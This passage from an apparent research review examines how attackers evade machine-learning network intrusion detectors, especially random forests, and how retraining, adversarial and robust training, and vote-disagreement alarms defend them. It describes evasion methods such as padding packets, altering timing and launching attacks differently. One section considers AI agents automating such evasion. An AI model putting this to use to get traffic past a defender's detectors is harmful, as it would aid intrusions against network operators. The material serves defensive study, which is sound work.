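The changes considered are small, such as stretching a gap between packets from 1 second to 1.1 seconds, adding one packet to a flow of ten, or padding a 500-byte packet to 520 bytes.

Flow 4 in the invented data shows why it matters that some features depend on others. It had 13 packets in 1.6 seconds, or 8.1 packets per second with an average gap of 0.13 seconds. Suppose a solver finds that the forest would classify it as benign if it lasted 2.6 seconds. Someone editing the record can change only the duration, but an attacker who spreads the same 13 packets over 2.6 seconds also lowers the rate to 5 packets per second and raises the average gap to 0.22 seconds.

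Trees that test the rate or the gap may then change their votes too, sometimes against the attacker. If 30 trees that test duration switch to benign while 20 trees that test the rate switch from benign to attack, the attacker gains a net 10 votes instead of 30. elShehaby and Matrawy call these unintended changes side effects and note that they can help or hurt the attacker.

Careless editing can produce flows that cannot exist. *Adaptative Perturbation Patterns* (2022) describes established attack methods that gave a single flow two contradictory connection states. One method also assigned the flow to both TCP and ICMP, although a flow uses only one protocol.

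The altered attack must also still do harm. A flood works by volume, so if an edit lowers its packet rate to that of ordinary browsing, the flow would not overwhelm anything, and benign is the correct label for the record. Counting this as a successful evasion makes the detector look weaker than it is. According to elShehaby and Matrawy, researchers who publish attacks focus on getting past the detector and rarely check whether the altered traffic is still malicious.

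Changes that an attacker can make to traffic can also weaken before they reach the detector. In *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026), small changes to packet timing lost some of their effect once the researchers saved the altered traffic as a packet file and read it back. Their detectors were autoencoders, neural networks that learn to reconstruct normal traffic. Forests often use the same kind of timing features, so timing attacks on them probably weaken in the same way.

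### Conflicting measurements on forests

Results from feature-space tests of forests range from near-total failure to near-perfect robustness. The lowest figure comes from *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, where a forest's accuracy fell from 99.98% on unaltered traffic to 26.8% at the smallest change tested. A forest has no gradient to follow, so the researchers computed the changes on a neural network they had trained for the same task, then gave the altered records to the forest. At that same change, the neural network, which the changes were designed to fool, was still 95.5% accurate.

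A detector that called every test record benign would have an accuracy of 26.9%, the share of benign flows in the test set, and an F1 of 0.114, weighted by class size. The forest scored 26.8% and 0.116, so it probably classified nearly all the altered records as benign. The paper states that benign classification failed too, but that is hard to reconcile with both scores.

The smallest change was 0.01, which the paper describes as 1% of a feature's range. But the researchers had standardized the features, so 0.01 is a hundredth of a standard deviation. Flow features are so skewed that this can be larger than a typical value. For example, if 999 flows last one second and one lasts ten hours, the standard deviation is about 1,140 seconds, and a hundredth of it is 11 seconds. Adding 11 seconds to a one-second flow could easily move it past every duration threshold that a forest uses to recognize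 short attacks.

The altered records were not feasible either. The method changes all 30 features at once, including the source port, the protocol number and the timestamp. The paper acknowledges that the result is "broken network packet samples". The researchers also altered the benign records, although an attacker has no control over other people's traffic.

*Evaluating Network Intrusion Detection Models for Enterprise Security* (Heydari and Nyarko, 2025) reports a less extreme result from a similar test on UNSW-NB15. The forest's accuracy was 87% on unaltered records, 70% when each feature could move by up to 1% of its range, and 49% at 5%. The neural network did worse, with 79%, 50% and 48%. Even a 1% limit can allow a large change, which would be 360 seconds in the example with the ten-hour flow.

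Heydari and Nyarko kept each value within its feature's range but describe no rule for keeping related features consistent. They also altered the whole test set, so the drop in accuracy includes both missed attacks and false alarms on benign flows. Their method needs gradients, which a forest doesn't provide, so they must have computed the changes on another model, most likely the neural network.

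The most favourable result is in *Detecting and Mitigating Adversarial Attacks* (Ibraheem, Kehinde and colleagues, July 2026), which reports 99.80% for a forest on CIC-IDS2017 and 81% for a deep neural network. It concludes that the forest withstands the same two gradient-based methods that defeated the forest in *Categorical Robustness Assessment*. The abstract omits which model supplied the gradients and whether the forest scored 99.80% on altered or unaltered records. Forests score about the same on unaltered records from this dataset with an ordinary random split, so the figure may not measure resistance to evasion.

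| Study | Changes computed on | Altered flows feasible? | Benign records | Forest's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Categorical Robustness Assessment* | A neural network | No | Altered too | 99.98% before, 26.8% after |
| Heydari and Nyarko | Probably a neural network | Only within each feature's range | Altered too | 87% before, 70% after (1% limit) |
| Ibraheem and colleagues | Unspecified | Unspecified | Unspecified | 99.80%, unclear whether before or after |

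Differences in method can account for most of the disagreement. Changes designed to fool a neural network cross a forest's thresholds only by chance. They cross many thresholds if the allowed change is large compared with the gaps between typical feature values, and few if it is small. The results therefore depend on how each study scaled its features, and none of the three studies shows how well the forest would withstand an attacker who searched the forest's own trees. The solver-based methods could measure that if the search also kept dependent features consistent and left the benign records unchanged.

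Forests look better when researchers keep the altered flows valid. In *Adaptative Perturbation Patterns*, a forest resisted altered traffic from household devices better than the other model tested, and the paper suggests that tree-based models may be inherently more robust to such changes. The result dates from 2022 and covers one collection of device traffic, but it fits the argument above, because rules for valid flows remove many of the changes that would otherwise cross a threshold.

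### An evasion sweep that left out forests

Atif and Ali, who also ran the September 2026 transfer tests, avoided some of these faults. They altered 15,000 attack flows from UNSW-NB15 and mixed them with 15,000 unaltered benign flows. They compared XGBoost with RoBERTa, a language model they fine-tuned to read flow records as text, but did not test a random forest.

Their attack moves each malicious flow in a straight line towards the average benign flow in the training data. A setting of 20% moves every feature that may change a fifth of the way. Six of the 29 features, including the protocol, stay fixed. Packet and byte counts remain whole numbers, no value goes below zero, and a flow cannot retransmit more bytes than it sent.

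| Distance covered | XGBoost's F1 | Language model's F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.997 | 0.994 |
| 5% | 0.972 | 0.970 |
| 10% | 0.970 | 0.980 |
| 15% | 0.692 | 0.955 |
| 20% | 0.619 | 0.968 |
| 30% | 0.741 | 0.955 |
| 40% | 0.820 | 0.888 |
| 50% | 0.772 | 0.945 |
| 70% | 0.655 | 0.925 |

XGBoost's F1 hardly changed up to 10%, then fell to 0.619 at 20%, where it caught only 45% of the attacks. Its false positive rate stayed at 0.57% because the benign flows never changed. XGBoost partly recovered at 40%, even though the attack flows were by then closer to the average benign flow. Atif and Ali suggest that as the attack flows move toward that average, they cross the thresholds of different trees in different directions, so some trees that had switched to benign switch back. They did not test this explanation.

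The sweep moves all the flows toward the same point without searching for the model's weakest spot, so it is not a worst case. An attacker who could inspect the trees would probably do more damage with smaller changes. The sweep is also unrealistic, because its rules do not keep a flow's packet rate consistent with its duration and packet count, and they change the traffic that the victim sends back. A flood moved 70% of the way to an average benign flow may no longer work as a flood.

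The language model's F1 stayed above 0.88, and its false positive rate was only 0.81%, but it may not have been recognising the attack. At 100%, every altered flow matches the average benign flow in all the features that may change. XGBoost classified that record as benign, but the language model still flagged it as an attack. Atif and Ali draw no conclusion from this because it amounts to a single decision. Still, averages contain unusual numbers, and a model that reads numbers as text might be reacting to how they look. The same language model flagged 78% of benign flows on another network.

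Speed is another obstacle to replacing trees with a language model. XGBoost processed roughly a million flows per second, about 5,800 times as many as the language model, which processed a few hundred at most. A network with a million flows an hour produces about 280 per second, so a single copy of the language model might not keep up.

Trees in a forest split on hard thresholds, as XGBoost's do, so a forest would probably also fail abruptly in places. It is unknown whether voting would soften the drop. The sweep tested boosted trees on one dataset, so 0.619 is not a result for forests.

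### The case that evasion is impractical

elShehaby and Matrawy reviewed research published since 2022 and listed what an attacker would need to evade a learned detector. Editing a record directly requires access to the detector's input, which lies inside the defender's system. They argue that an attacker with that much access has easier options, and that the problem is then no longer one of machine learning.

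Changing packets is more plausible, but elShehaby and Matrawy identify several obstacles.

- The attacker has to know which features the detector uses and how it processes them. Many attacks described as requiring no knowledge of the model assume that the attacker knows its features.
- The altered packets have to remain valid and still carry out the attack.
- Side effects on dependent features can cancel the intended change.
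- The detector reports to the defender's security staff, so the attacker rarely learns whether a change worked.

The lack of feedback matters most for forests, because attackers can find a forest's thresholds by trial and error only if they learn which flows raise an alarm. Earlier work, including *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2021), describes two ways to get such information. Attackers can observe how the detector responds to different inputs, or build a substitute detector and hope that whatever fools it also fools the real one.

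elShehaby and Matrawy consider three approaches the most practical, and find a weakness in each. Attackers can change their traffic blindly, which may not help. They can infer the detector's behaviour from clues such as response times, but these also vary with network load, and collecting them takes a long stay on the network. Or they can train a substitute detector, but in the leading study of this approach, the attacker had half of the target's training data. Retraining adds a further difficulty, since a substitute that matches last week's detector may not match this week's.

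elShehaby and Matrawy also cite work by Apruzzese and colleagues, who brought together academics and practitioners and could not identify a real attacker who had used gradients to craft an attack. That is weak evidence, because defenders are least likely to notice the evasions that succeed. elShehaby and Matrawy do not claim that evasion is impossible, and they accept that the three approaches could be dangerous.

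### Padding packets without feedback

Apruzzese and colleagues tested the blind approach in *When Adversarial Perturbations meet Concept Drift* (2024), using traffic from a real organisation with more than 300 machines. The simulated attackers received no feedback and did not know how the detector worked or that its accuracy had declined as traffic changed. They padded their malicious packets with between 1 and 100 random bytes. The study covered 48 detectors in two settings, one spanning eight days and the other four years.

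The padding lowered the detection rate when the traffic had drifted away from the training data, but in some cases it made the attacks easier to detect. A forest's thresholds may explain why. Suppose most trees vote for an attack if a flow sends more than 500 bytes, and a botnet has changed so that its flows now send 480. The forest already misses them. An attacker who adds 60 bytes as a precaution brings each flow to 540 bytes, which raises an alarm. The attacker would stop padding only if they could see the alarms.

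This supports elShehaby and Matrawy's claim that blind changes are unreliable, but it doesn't show that they are useless, since detection fell overall. The results cover the 48 detectors in general, so they don't establish how much padding helps or hurts against forests in particular. Verkerken and colleagues also object to padding packets in a recording. Larger packets use more bandwidth, so on a live network some might arrive in a different order or need resending, which a modified recording cannot reproduce.

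### Launching the same attack differently

Verkerken and colleagues give the strongest reply to elShehaby and Matrawy. They agree that attackers can't edit records, but show that attackers may not need to. An attacker who expects to be detected can run the same attack with a different option or program. The packets are genuine, the attack still works, and every dependent feature changes consistently.

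Researchers had largely overlooked what attackers can change in real traffic. Verkerken and colleagues collected 316 papers and examined the 201 that appeared to test attacks on learned detectors. None had attackers change how they launched the attack, and only 12 collected traffic from a real network.

They then trained five kinds of model to recognize password guessing against a remote-login server, and tested them on a variant that spread the same login attempts differently across connections. They used corrected versions of the two benchmarks and a real home network with more than 35 devices. The table gives the share of attack flows that the forest detected.

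| Training data | Attacks like those in training | Changed password guessing |
|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS2017, password guessing only | 99.8% | 49.0% |
| CIC-IDS2017, all attack types | over 99.9% | 7.3% |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018, password guessing only | 100% | 0% |
| Home network, password guessing only | 100% | 0% |

On the home network, the forest also missed every attack flow when Verkerken and colleagues trained it on the changed variant and tested it on the original. Adding other attack types to the training data did not help. A gradient-boosting model caught 98.6% of the changed flows after training on password guessing alone, but fewer than 0.1% after training on every attack in CIC-IDS2017. The support vector machine and the neural network caught all the flows in one of the two directions of training and testing on the home network, so the outcome depends on the model as well as the attack.

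This resembles the tests that left out an attack family, except that here the attacker creates the unfamiliar traffic on purpose. The forest had never trained on the changed variant. Average flow duration differed more than fourfold between the variants, and one variant's flows had 155% more packets from the server than the other's. Attackers can't set the server's replies directly, but they can influence them by changing what they request.

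Even experts could not predict these differences. From their knowledge of the attack, Verkerken and colleagues expected about six times as many packets in one variant as in the other. They edited real records to match, multiplying or dividing the packet and byte counts by six and updating the dependent features. The forest perfectly detected the attack that the edited records were meant to imitate, but it missed all of the edited records. An edited record that obeys every consistency rule can therefore evade a forest that would detect the real attack.

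Other changes to the attack had less effect. Verkerken and colleagues tried 24 combinations of longer delays, lost packets and similar disturbances, and separately changed the attacking machine's operating system. Only the forest trained on the 2018 data failed completely. Every other model, including the single decision tree trained on the same data, still caught at least 73% of the flows. The forest may have failed because choosing features at random makes it use more of them, including details specific to the test network that the single tree ignored.

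An attack can be noticed even at a low detection rate if it involves many flows, as password guessing usually does. If a forest catches 7.3% of the attack's flows and the attacker opens 1,000 connections, the operator gets about 73 alarms, compared with none at a 0% detection rate. A busy analyst might still overlook the 73 alarms among false ones.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. elShehaby and Matrawy mainly doubt attacks that calculate a precise change and then try to turn it into packets. Verkerken and colleagues describe changes that attackers can make without calculation, gradients, access to the detector or knowledge of its features. Some researchers might not call that evasion of a classifier, since the change to the record is large and the attacker never aims at a threshold, but the attack still gets past the operator's detector.

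It is still disputed how often an attacker without feedback would choose a change that works. The main experiments concern password guessing, and most of the network disturbances did little. An attacker who can't tell which changes work may still try several, because each takes almost no effort.

### Whether AI agents lower the cost

One reason to doubt that attackers will evade detectors is that evasion takes too much skill and time. AI agents, language models that carry out long tasks by running programs themselves, could reduce both. An agent could generate practice traffic, train a substitute detector and check that an altered attack still works. This would mostly help with the elaborate attacks that elShehaby and Matrawy consider too demanding, since changing how an attack is launched is already easy for a person.

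Testing whether an agent can break into a simulated company network that nobody is defending does not show whether it can do so without a classifier flagging its traffic.

An agent can produce a hundred variants of an attack in the time a person needs for one, but it still has to learn which of them raised an alarm. It might infer this from the defender's reaction, for instance if a machine it controls loses its connection, but by then the defender has noticed. Agents therefore weaken the argument about labour costs more than the argument about missing feedback. Measuring their effect would require running agents against a network with a working detector and recording how many of their flows it flags.

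## Retraining, hardening and other defences

### Retraining on recent traffic

Operators retrain detectors to keep up with changing traffic, and this may also hinder evasion. An attacker who studies Monday's detector and attacks on Wednesday faces a different one. elShehaby and Matrawy tested this on three consecutive days of CSE-CIC-IDS2018. For each day, they retrained the detector on a random sample from all the days so far, so that it would not forget earlier traffic. They altered the test records with three gradient methods, using full knowledge of the first day's detector, and tested each day's version on them.

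The first day's detectors lost much of their accuracy. One retraining brought accuracy and F1 back above 90% for every detector, and both stayed there after the next. Ordinary retraining was enough, with no altered records in the training data.

The detectors were two neural networks and a linear support vector machine, and the study used a forest only to rank the features beforehand. elShehaby and Matrawy attribute the recovery to retraining, which shifts the models' weights so that changes computed for the old weights no longer fit. A forest has thresholds instead, and trees grown on similar traffic tend to choose similar ones. If password guessing keeps producing short connections, trees trained on Monday's and Wednesday's traffic will both split near 2 seconds, and an attack stretched to 2.5 seconds may pass both. Changes computed for a different model can also fool a forest. The forest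 in *Categorical Robustness Assessment* collapsed under large changes computed on a neural network.

The dataset probably helped too. Different attacks ran on different days, so each retraining may have changed the detectors more than retraining on a day of ordinary traffic would.

The evidence on retraining forests covers only ordinary changes in traffic. Viegas et al. and Horchulhack et al. largely preserved their forests' accuracy on the MAWI archive by retraining every week or month, but nobody was altering that traffic to evade the forests.

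An attacker can also keep up with the retraining. *NetGuise* (Wu, Divakaran and Gurusamy, 2026) studied this in a censorship setting. The censor's classifier identifies the application behind an encrypted connection from its first 30 packets, and the evader wants blocked traffic to pass as one particular permitted application. The evader may pad and delay packets, but may not shrink, reorder or add any. In each round, the evader trained a new program to alter traffic, and the censor then trained a new classifier on equal parts of original and altered traffic, all correctly labelled.

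| Times the censor has retrained | Altered connections that pass as the chosen application |
|---|---|
| 0 | 82.4% |
| 1 | 62.8% |
| 2 | 52.4% |
| 3 | 46.8% |
| 4 | 43.5% |

The first retraining reduced the evasion rate by 19.6 percentage points, and the fourth by only 3.3. A simpler method, which applies the same learned changes to every connection, lost effectiveness sooner, falling from 18.4% to 5.5% in two rounds. Retraining therefore works well against an attacker who repeats one trick, if the defender can find and label examples of it.

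The 43.5% is probably too high for live traffic, because the evader saw all 30 packets before altering the first. Against classifiers that were not retrained, average success on the same traffic fell from 82.0% to 33.2% when the evader had to decide how to alter each packet before seeing the next. The evader also controlled a relay beyond the censor that could pad and delay the replies, which an ordinary intruder lacks. Wu and colleagues tested a naive Bayes classifier, a support vector machine and two neural networks, so these results do not cover forests either.

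Retraining on live traffic risks poisoning, in which an attacker gets misleading records into the training data. elShehaby and Matrawy cite a case in which attackers used poisoning to plant a backdoor in a detector for connected devices, which then classified malicious traffic as benign. A careless operator can do similar damage by using the detector's own classifications as training labels, because every attack it missed then enters the next training set as a benign flow.

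### Training on evading examples

Adversarial training is a more direct defence. It expands the training data with records that fool the model, labelled correctly. Kantchelian and colleagues did this in 2016 with boosted trees that distinguished handwritten 2s from 6s. Before growing each tree, they altered all 11,876 training images, changing at most 28 of the 784 pixels in each. They used their fast search to choose changes intended to do the most damage to the current model's predictions. They then trained the next tree on the original and altered images together, and repeated this for 1,000 rounds.

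The hardened model needed trees with six levels instead of four, and misclassified slightly fewer ordinary test images (0.20% against 0.25%). An attacker had to change more pixels to fool it than to fool any other model in the study. By the other three distances, which measure the size of the changes, it was easier to fool than the boosted model without hardening. A likely reason is that hardening spread the trees' decisions over many pixels, so altering a few achieves little, but slightly changing many can still cross many thresholds.

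The exact solver had not finished with the hardened model after a day, so Kantchelian and colleagues used the best evasion it had found within an hour. The smallest change that evades the model can be no larger than the one they used. The model is therefore at least as weak as reported under the three distances where it got worse, and may be less robust than reported under the one where it improved.

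This method does not transfer directly to a forest, because the trees grow independently and there is no partly built model to attack. A defender would have to grow a whole forest, find records that fool it, and grow another. The exact solver is too slow to supply those records, since it can take up to an hour to produce one, according to *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019).

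Thompson and Suomalainen (2025), in *GAOR*, tried adversarial training on forests and XGBoost with two network datasets, one of them from a 5G test network. They trained the models on records altered by a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly selected, combined and mutated those that evaded detection best. They then tested the models on records that another method had altered to fool either XGBoost or LightGBM. The table gives the models' accuracy on those test records.

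| Model | Records altered to fool XGBoost | Records altered to fool LightGBM |
|---|---|---|
| Forest | 100% | 40% |
| Forest trained with the genetic algorithm | 60% | 20% |
| XGBoost | 100% | 80% |
| XGBoost trained with the genetic algorithm | 40% | 100% |

The hardened forest did worse in both tests. But the accuracies are all multiples of 20%, as they would be if each test used five records. In that case, 40% and 20% differ by only one record. These figures are too coarse to show that hardening harmed the forest, and there is no sign in them that it helped.

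In *AMDS*, Olukola and Rahimi (2026) ran a larger test, combining the votes of six models on flows from CSE-CIC-IDS2018: a decision tree, a forest of 100 trees, XGBoost, LightGBM, logistic regression and a small neural network. They trained one version normally and hardened another by training it on half ordinary records and half records altered by a single gradient method. Averaged over seven kinds of altered record, the hardened version was 80.3% accurate and the ordinary one 80.9%.

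The ordinary version already reached 92.5% accuracy on records altered by gradient methods, so hardening had little to add there. Both versions did much worse on cruder changes. Adding random noise to every feature, scaled to a twentieth of its standard deviation, cut the ordinary version's accuracy to 54.5% and the hardened version's to 53.4%. Moving every feature up by a twentieth of its standard deviation left both at about 49%. As with the digits, hardening against one kind of change gave no protection against another. Olukola and Rahimi do not give separate results for the forest. They also edited records directly, so many of the altered flows may be impossible to send.

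### Choosing splits by their worst case

Another approach keeps the same training data but changes how the thresholds in each tree are chosen. Ordinary training scores a test by how well it separates the classes in the records as they are. Robust training allows for an attacker who can move any record by up to a fixed amount. Records close to the threshold could then fall on either side, so robust training scores the test on the arrangement that separates the classes worst.

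A small example, modelled on a six-point diagram by Chen and colleagues, shows the effect. Suppose four attacks last 0.4, 0.7, 1.0 and 1.9 seconds, two benign flows last 2.1 and 3.5 seconds, and any duration can change by up to 0.3 seconds. The impurity before splitting is 0.44.

| Threshold | Drop in impurity, unaltered flows | Drop in impurity, worst case | Correct, unaltered | Correct, worst case |
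|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.45 s | 0.22 | 0.22 | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| 2.0 s | 0.44 | 0.03 | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| 2.8 s | 0.18 | 0.18 | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 |

An ordinary tree splits at 2.0 seconds, which separates the classes perfectly. But the flows of 1.9 and 2.1 seconds both lie within 0.3 seconds of that threshold. If they swap sides, the short group holds three attacks and a benign flow, the long group holds one of each, and the split barely separates the classes. The robust tree splits at 1.45 seconds instead. No flow lies within 0.3 seconds of that threshold, so the result is the same with or without an attacker, but the tree always misses the 1.9-second attack.

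The result depends on which flows the intruder can change. An intruder can't alter other people's connections, so the benign flows should stay fixed, and Chen and colleagues' method allows for that. If only attacks can move, the worst case for a split at 2.0 seconds is that the 1.9-second attack crosses it. The drop is then 0.22, the same as for a split at 1.45 seconds, so there is no reason to choose the lower split and put the 1.9-second attack on the wrong side in advance.

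Finding the exact worst case takes a lot of computation. With 20 records near a threshold, there are more than a million ways to divide them between the two sides, and the calculation has to be repeated for every candidate threshold. Chen and colleagues instead take the uncertain records one at a time and put each on whichever side makes the split look worse. In the example, this shortcut finds the true worst case. On four benchmark datasets, it found a worse arrangement in 88% to nearly 100% of the splits evaluated than an earlier robust method did, so the trees trained against a stronger attacker.

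They grew forests of 20 to 100 trees in this way and used the exact solver from 2016 to measure the smallest L∞ change to an input that made a forest misclassify it. The table compares these forests with ordinary ones.

| Dataset | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, robust | Average smallest change, ordinary | Average smallest change, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 2 or 6 | 99.4% | 99.4% | 0.041 | 0.266 |
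| Breast cancer | 99.3% | 98.5% | 0.238 | 0.387 |
| RNA sequences | 96.5% | 89.4% | 0.033 | 0.068 |
| Engine misfires | 97.9% | 92.3% | 0.028 | 0.111 |

On the digits the gain was large and free. On the RNA data, the false positive rate nearly doubled, from 3.0% to 5.7%.

About 90% of the records in the misfire test belong to one class, and the robust forest almost never predicts the other. Its accuracy and false positive rate imply that it found only about 19% of the rare class, whereas the ordinary forest found about 92%. A model that nearly always gives the same answer is robust because few changes to the input will alter that answer. Where attacks are rare, the same training could produce a detector with impressive robustness figures that misses most attacks. Robustness results should therefore be reported with recall on attacks.

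### Different costs for different features

The attacker described so far could change every feature by the same amount in either direction. Real attackers can't, because adding packets to a connection is easy but removing packets that the attack needs is hard. Chen and colleagues let the defender rate how hard each feature is to increase and to decrease, using four levels of difficulty. They then train the robust tree against large changes where those are easy for the attacker and small changes where they are hard.

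Their test case was spam links on Twitter, described by 25 features. A spammer's links often pass through a long chain of redirecting servers. Spammers can make the chain look longer at almost no cost, but shortening the geographical distance it covers means renting machines in particular places, so the researchers assumed that distance is hard to reduce. They trained boosted trees on 295,870 links and tested them on 126,802. They then calculated the smallest change that would let an attacker who knows the whole model evade detection, giving more weight to changes in features that are hard to alter.

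| Model | Accuracy | False positive rate | Average cost of evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.4% | 0.9% | 0.010 |
| Earlier robust method, every feature moves up to 0.03 | 96.6% | 5.5% | 0.080 |
| Earlier robust method, every feature moves up to 0.10 | 91.9% | 12.0% | 0.156 |
| Cost-aware, most accurate of the two shown | 97.8% | 2.7% | 0.104 |
| Cost-aware, hardest of its group to evade | 96.5% | 4.1% | 0.106 |

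The cost-aware models gain more robustness for the accuracy they lose. The more accurate one beats the first uniform model on all three measures, because it doesn't give up accuracy to defend against changes that are too costly for an attacker to make. The paper's main result, a 10.6-fold increase in the cost of evasion, comes from the last row. The uniform method can raise the cost further, but it then flags more benign links. With an allowance of 0.05 for every feature, the cost was 0.133 and the false positive rate 7.3%. Some of the gain over the ordinary model may come from size, because that model had 30 trees while the others had 150 deeper ones.

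Assuming a stronger attacker did not always help. Chen and colleagues trained 19 cost-aware models with different allowances for how far an attacker could shift the features. One that allowed a shift of 0.32 in the features easiest to change had a false positive rate of 9.6% and an evasion cost of only 0.034. The allowances therefore need tuning.

In flow records, a sender can easily stretch a connection or pad its packets, so generous allowances for increases in duration and bytes are a reasonable starting point. Speeding up an attack or sending less may have drawbacks for the attacker, so the allowances for decreases can be smaller. However, the method gives each feature its own range, so it cannot express that a longer flow with the same packets must have a lower packet rate. The test used boosted trees and spam links, so how a forest trained this way would perform on network flows is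 unknown.

Chen and colleagues also describe earlier work on malware by Incer and colleagues, which uses the same imbalance more strictly. If attackers can easily add things but not remove them, a detector can be built so that additions never lower its suspicion score, which makes padding useless. This rule fits network traffic less well. In the ten invented flows, the attacks are the short connections with few packets, so the two most useful tests are "duration under 2 seconds" and "packets under 20". The rule would forbid both tests, because each lowers the score as its feature rises.

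### What robust training costs

Chen and colleagues' method is one of several for growing robust trees. Gerlach and colleagues compared six of them with ordinary forests and boosted trees on six tables, none of which contained network traffic. They tuned each method for accuracy with and without an attacker, then timed the training of the final model. Groot and Robust Boost represent the choice a defender faces. Groot works in forests and, with little extra computation, finds the split at each node that performs best in the worst case. Robust Boost is a boosting method built from robust trees. The table gives accuracy under attack.

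| Dataset | Ordinary forest | Groot forest | Robust Boost | Training time, ordinary forest | Training time, Groot forest | Training time, Robust Boost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 10% | 76% | 78% | 0.3 s | 2.5 s | 2,823 s |
| Malware | 41% | 58% | 60% | 0.6 s | 3.2 s | 442 s |
| Radar signals | 83% | 92% | 90% | 0.2 s | 0.5 s | 36 s |
| Wine | 86% | 86% | 83% | 0.1 s | 0.4 s | 11 s |
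| Credit | 70% | 69% | 72% | 0.04 s | 0.6 s | 15 s |
| Census | 84% | 84% | 85% | 0.3 s | 0.6 s | 287 s |

The Groot forests were about as accurate as ordinary ones on unaltered records, except on the credit data, where they were three points less accurate. They took a few seconds longer to train and removed most of the ordinary forests' weakness on the fraud and malware data. They made little difference on the other three datasets (wine, credit and census), where ordinary forests were already robust. Gerlach and colleagues conclude that tuning an ordinary forest for robustness can compete with robust training on some datasets.

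To tune a robust forest, the defender has to measure the robustness of every candidate, and verifying a Groot forest took 10 to 100 times longer than training it. Robust Boost was slow to train but about ten times faster to verify. Treant, another method for robust trees, needed nearly 50 minutes for a table of 351 records and ran out of time on the three largest tables, even though Gerlach and colleagues had cut those to 10,000 records. Intrusion datasets have hundreds of times as many records, so a defender could still train a Groot forest on them but would have to check its robustness on a sample.

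The fraud figures need the same caution as the engine data. Robust Boost scored 78% both with and without the attacker, but a model that nearly always predicted the more common class would also score about the same in both cases. Gerlach and colleagues warn that such models gain robustness easily, and they do not report recall. They also allowed the attacker only tiny changes, of 0.007 on the malware data and 0.00015 on the fraud data. A forest that withstands these changes has no particular protection against an attacker who launches the same attack with another program. In Verkerken and colleagues' tests, switching programs changed the average flow duration more than fourfold.

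### Removing features and watching for longer

A defender can stop using features that are easy to alter, instead of preparing for altered ones. Removing shortcut features has a different aim, which is to help a forest work on another network. Wu and colleagues tested dropping easily altered features on five kinds of encrypted traffic, including chat and video streaming. They also tested watching each connection for longer, and trained a new classifier for every setting.

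| What the classifier uses | Macro-F1 on unaltered traffic | Altered connections that pass as the chosen application |
|---|---|---|
| First 30 packets, all features | 97.2% | 82.4% |
| First 50 packets, all features | 98.8% | 43.6% |
| First 100 packets, all features | 97.7% | 26.1% |
| First 30 packets, without packet sizes | 62.1% | 42.3% |
| First 30 packets, only their directions | 41.5% | 2.7% |

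Removing the features that the evader could change protected the classifier but made it nearly useless. The evader could pad and delay packets but not change which side sent them, so a classifier that used only packet directions was almost immune to evasion, but its macro-F1 on unaltered traffic was only 41.5%.

Flow records have the same problem. In the ten invented flows, the sender controls both columns, so removing everything the attacker can change would leave an empty table. Doing the same with Debicha and colleagues' list leaves the protocol, the ports and the victim's replies, which an attacker can still influence. A milder version is to rank features by how easily an attacker can change them and drop only the worst. elShehaby and Matrawy describe a score for this from their earlier work, which can be used to choose resistant features before training or to mask weak ones afterwards.

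Watching traffic for longer looks far better in the table, since the classifier lost no accuracy on unaltered traffic. Part of the gain comes from dilution. If an evader adds 200 bytes to each of the first 30 packets, the average packet length rises by 200 bytes over those packets, but by only 120 over 50 packets and 60 over 100. The later packets also reflect what the application really does.

However, the evader in these tests altered only the first 30 packets, however many the classifier watched. An evader who knew that the censor was watching 100 packets would keep padding and delaying beyond the first 30. That would take more bandwidth and time, but the tests do not show how much protection would be left. Watching more packets also means the defender must track each connection for longer and decide later.

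Many forests in intrusion detection already have this protection against padding, because a flow record usually summarises a whole connection. But the alarm comes only after the connection has ended or the exporter has closed the record. To block attacks in progress, an operator has to classify from the first packets, where padding works best.

### Disagreement among the trees as an alarm

Every defence so far changes the detector. An easier option is to leave the forest as it is and look at how its votes split. The operator could send flows with a divided vote to an analyst, since familiar benign flows usually get nearly unanimous votes. An attacker who makes the smallest change that works only just flips the majority. In the earlier forest of three trees, stretching the attack to 2.1 seconds and 510 bytes left one tree still voting for an attack. In a forest of 300 trees, the smallest evasion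 may leave 149 trees voting for an attack and 151 against.

With two classes, flagging every flow that at least a quarter of the trees classify as malicious amounts to lowering the alarm threshold from 50% of the votes to 25%. This produces more false alarms, and their number depends on how many benign flows split the vote. On a network with a million benign flows an hour, a split vote on one in 1,000 would give analysts 1,000 extra cases an hour.

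An attacker can also make a larger change than the smallest one that produces a wrong answer. The Veritas search, which Cascioli and colleagues used on forests, looks for inputs that the forest misclassifies with the most confidence, and the trees disagree little on such inputs. The trees may also agree on a wrong answer when an attack is unfamiliar. All five trees in the hand-built forest classified the slow denial-of-service flow as benign. In Zaro's tests, a forest trained without port scans missed about half of them, even with its threshold set to flag 1% of benign flows.

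Olukola and Rahimi tested a related signal, disagreement among their six different models. They measured how much the models' probabilities for each class varied, how uncertain the combined prediction was, and how far the flow lay from average benign traffic. None of the three separated altered from unaltered records well on its own, with AUCs from 0.138 to 0.549, where 0.5 is guessing.

Combining the signals appeared to work better. With weights chosen for each kind of alteration, the AUC was about 0.75 for four of the gradient methods, and disagreement had the largest weight. For records with every feature raised by the same fraction of its standard deviation, the AUC was 0.988, almost entirely because of uncertainty and distance from benign traffic. A final version guessed the type of alteration, then applied the weights for that type, and had an average AUC of 0.942.

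The alarm performed much worse. Olukola and Rahimi set its threshold to flag 10% of unaltered records, but it flagged only 2.4% and 1.8% of the records altered by two standard gradient methods, and 14% of those altered by a third. An alarm that flags altered records less often than unaltered ones is useless, and these rates are hard to reconcile with an AUC of 0.942. On UNSW-NB15, where the altered records cut the six models' accuracy to 52.9%, the complete system scored 52.7%.

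Six models of different types are likely to disagree more often than the trees of one forest, which share training records and often split on the same features near the same thresholds. A divided vote among the trees may still expose an attacker who makes only the smallest change needed to evade detection, but it is probably a poor way to detect one who goes well past the threshold.
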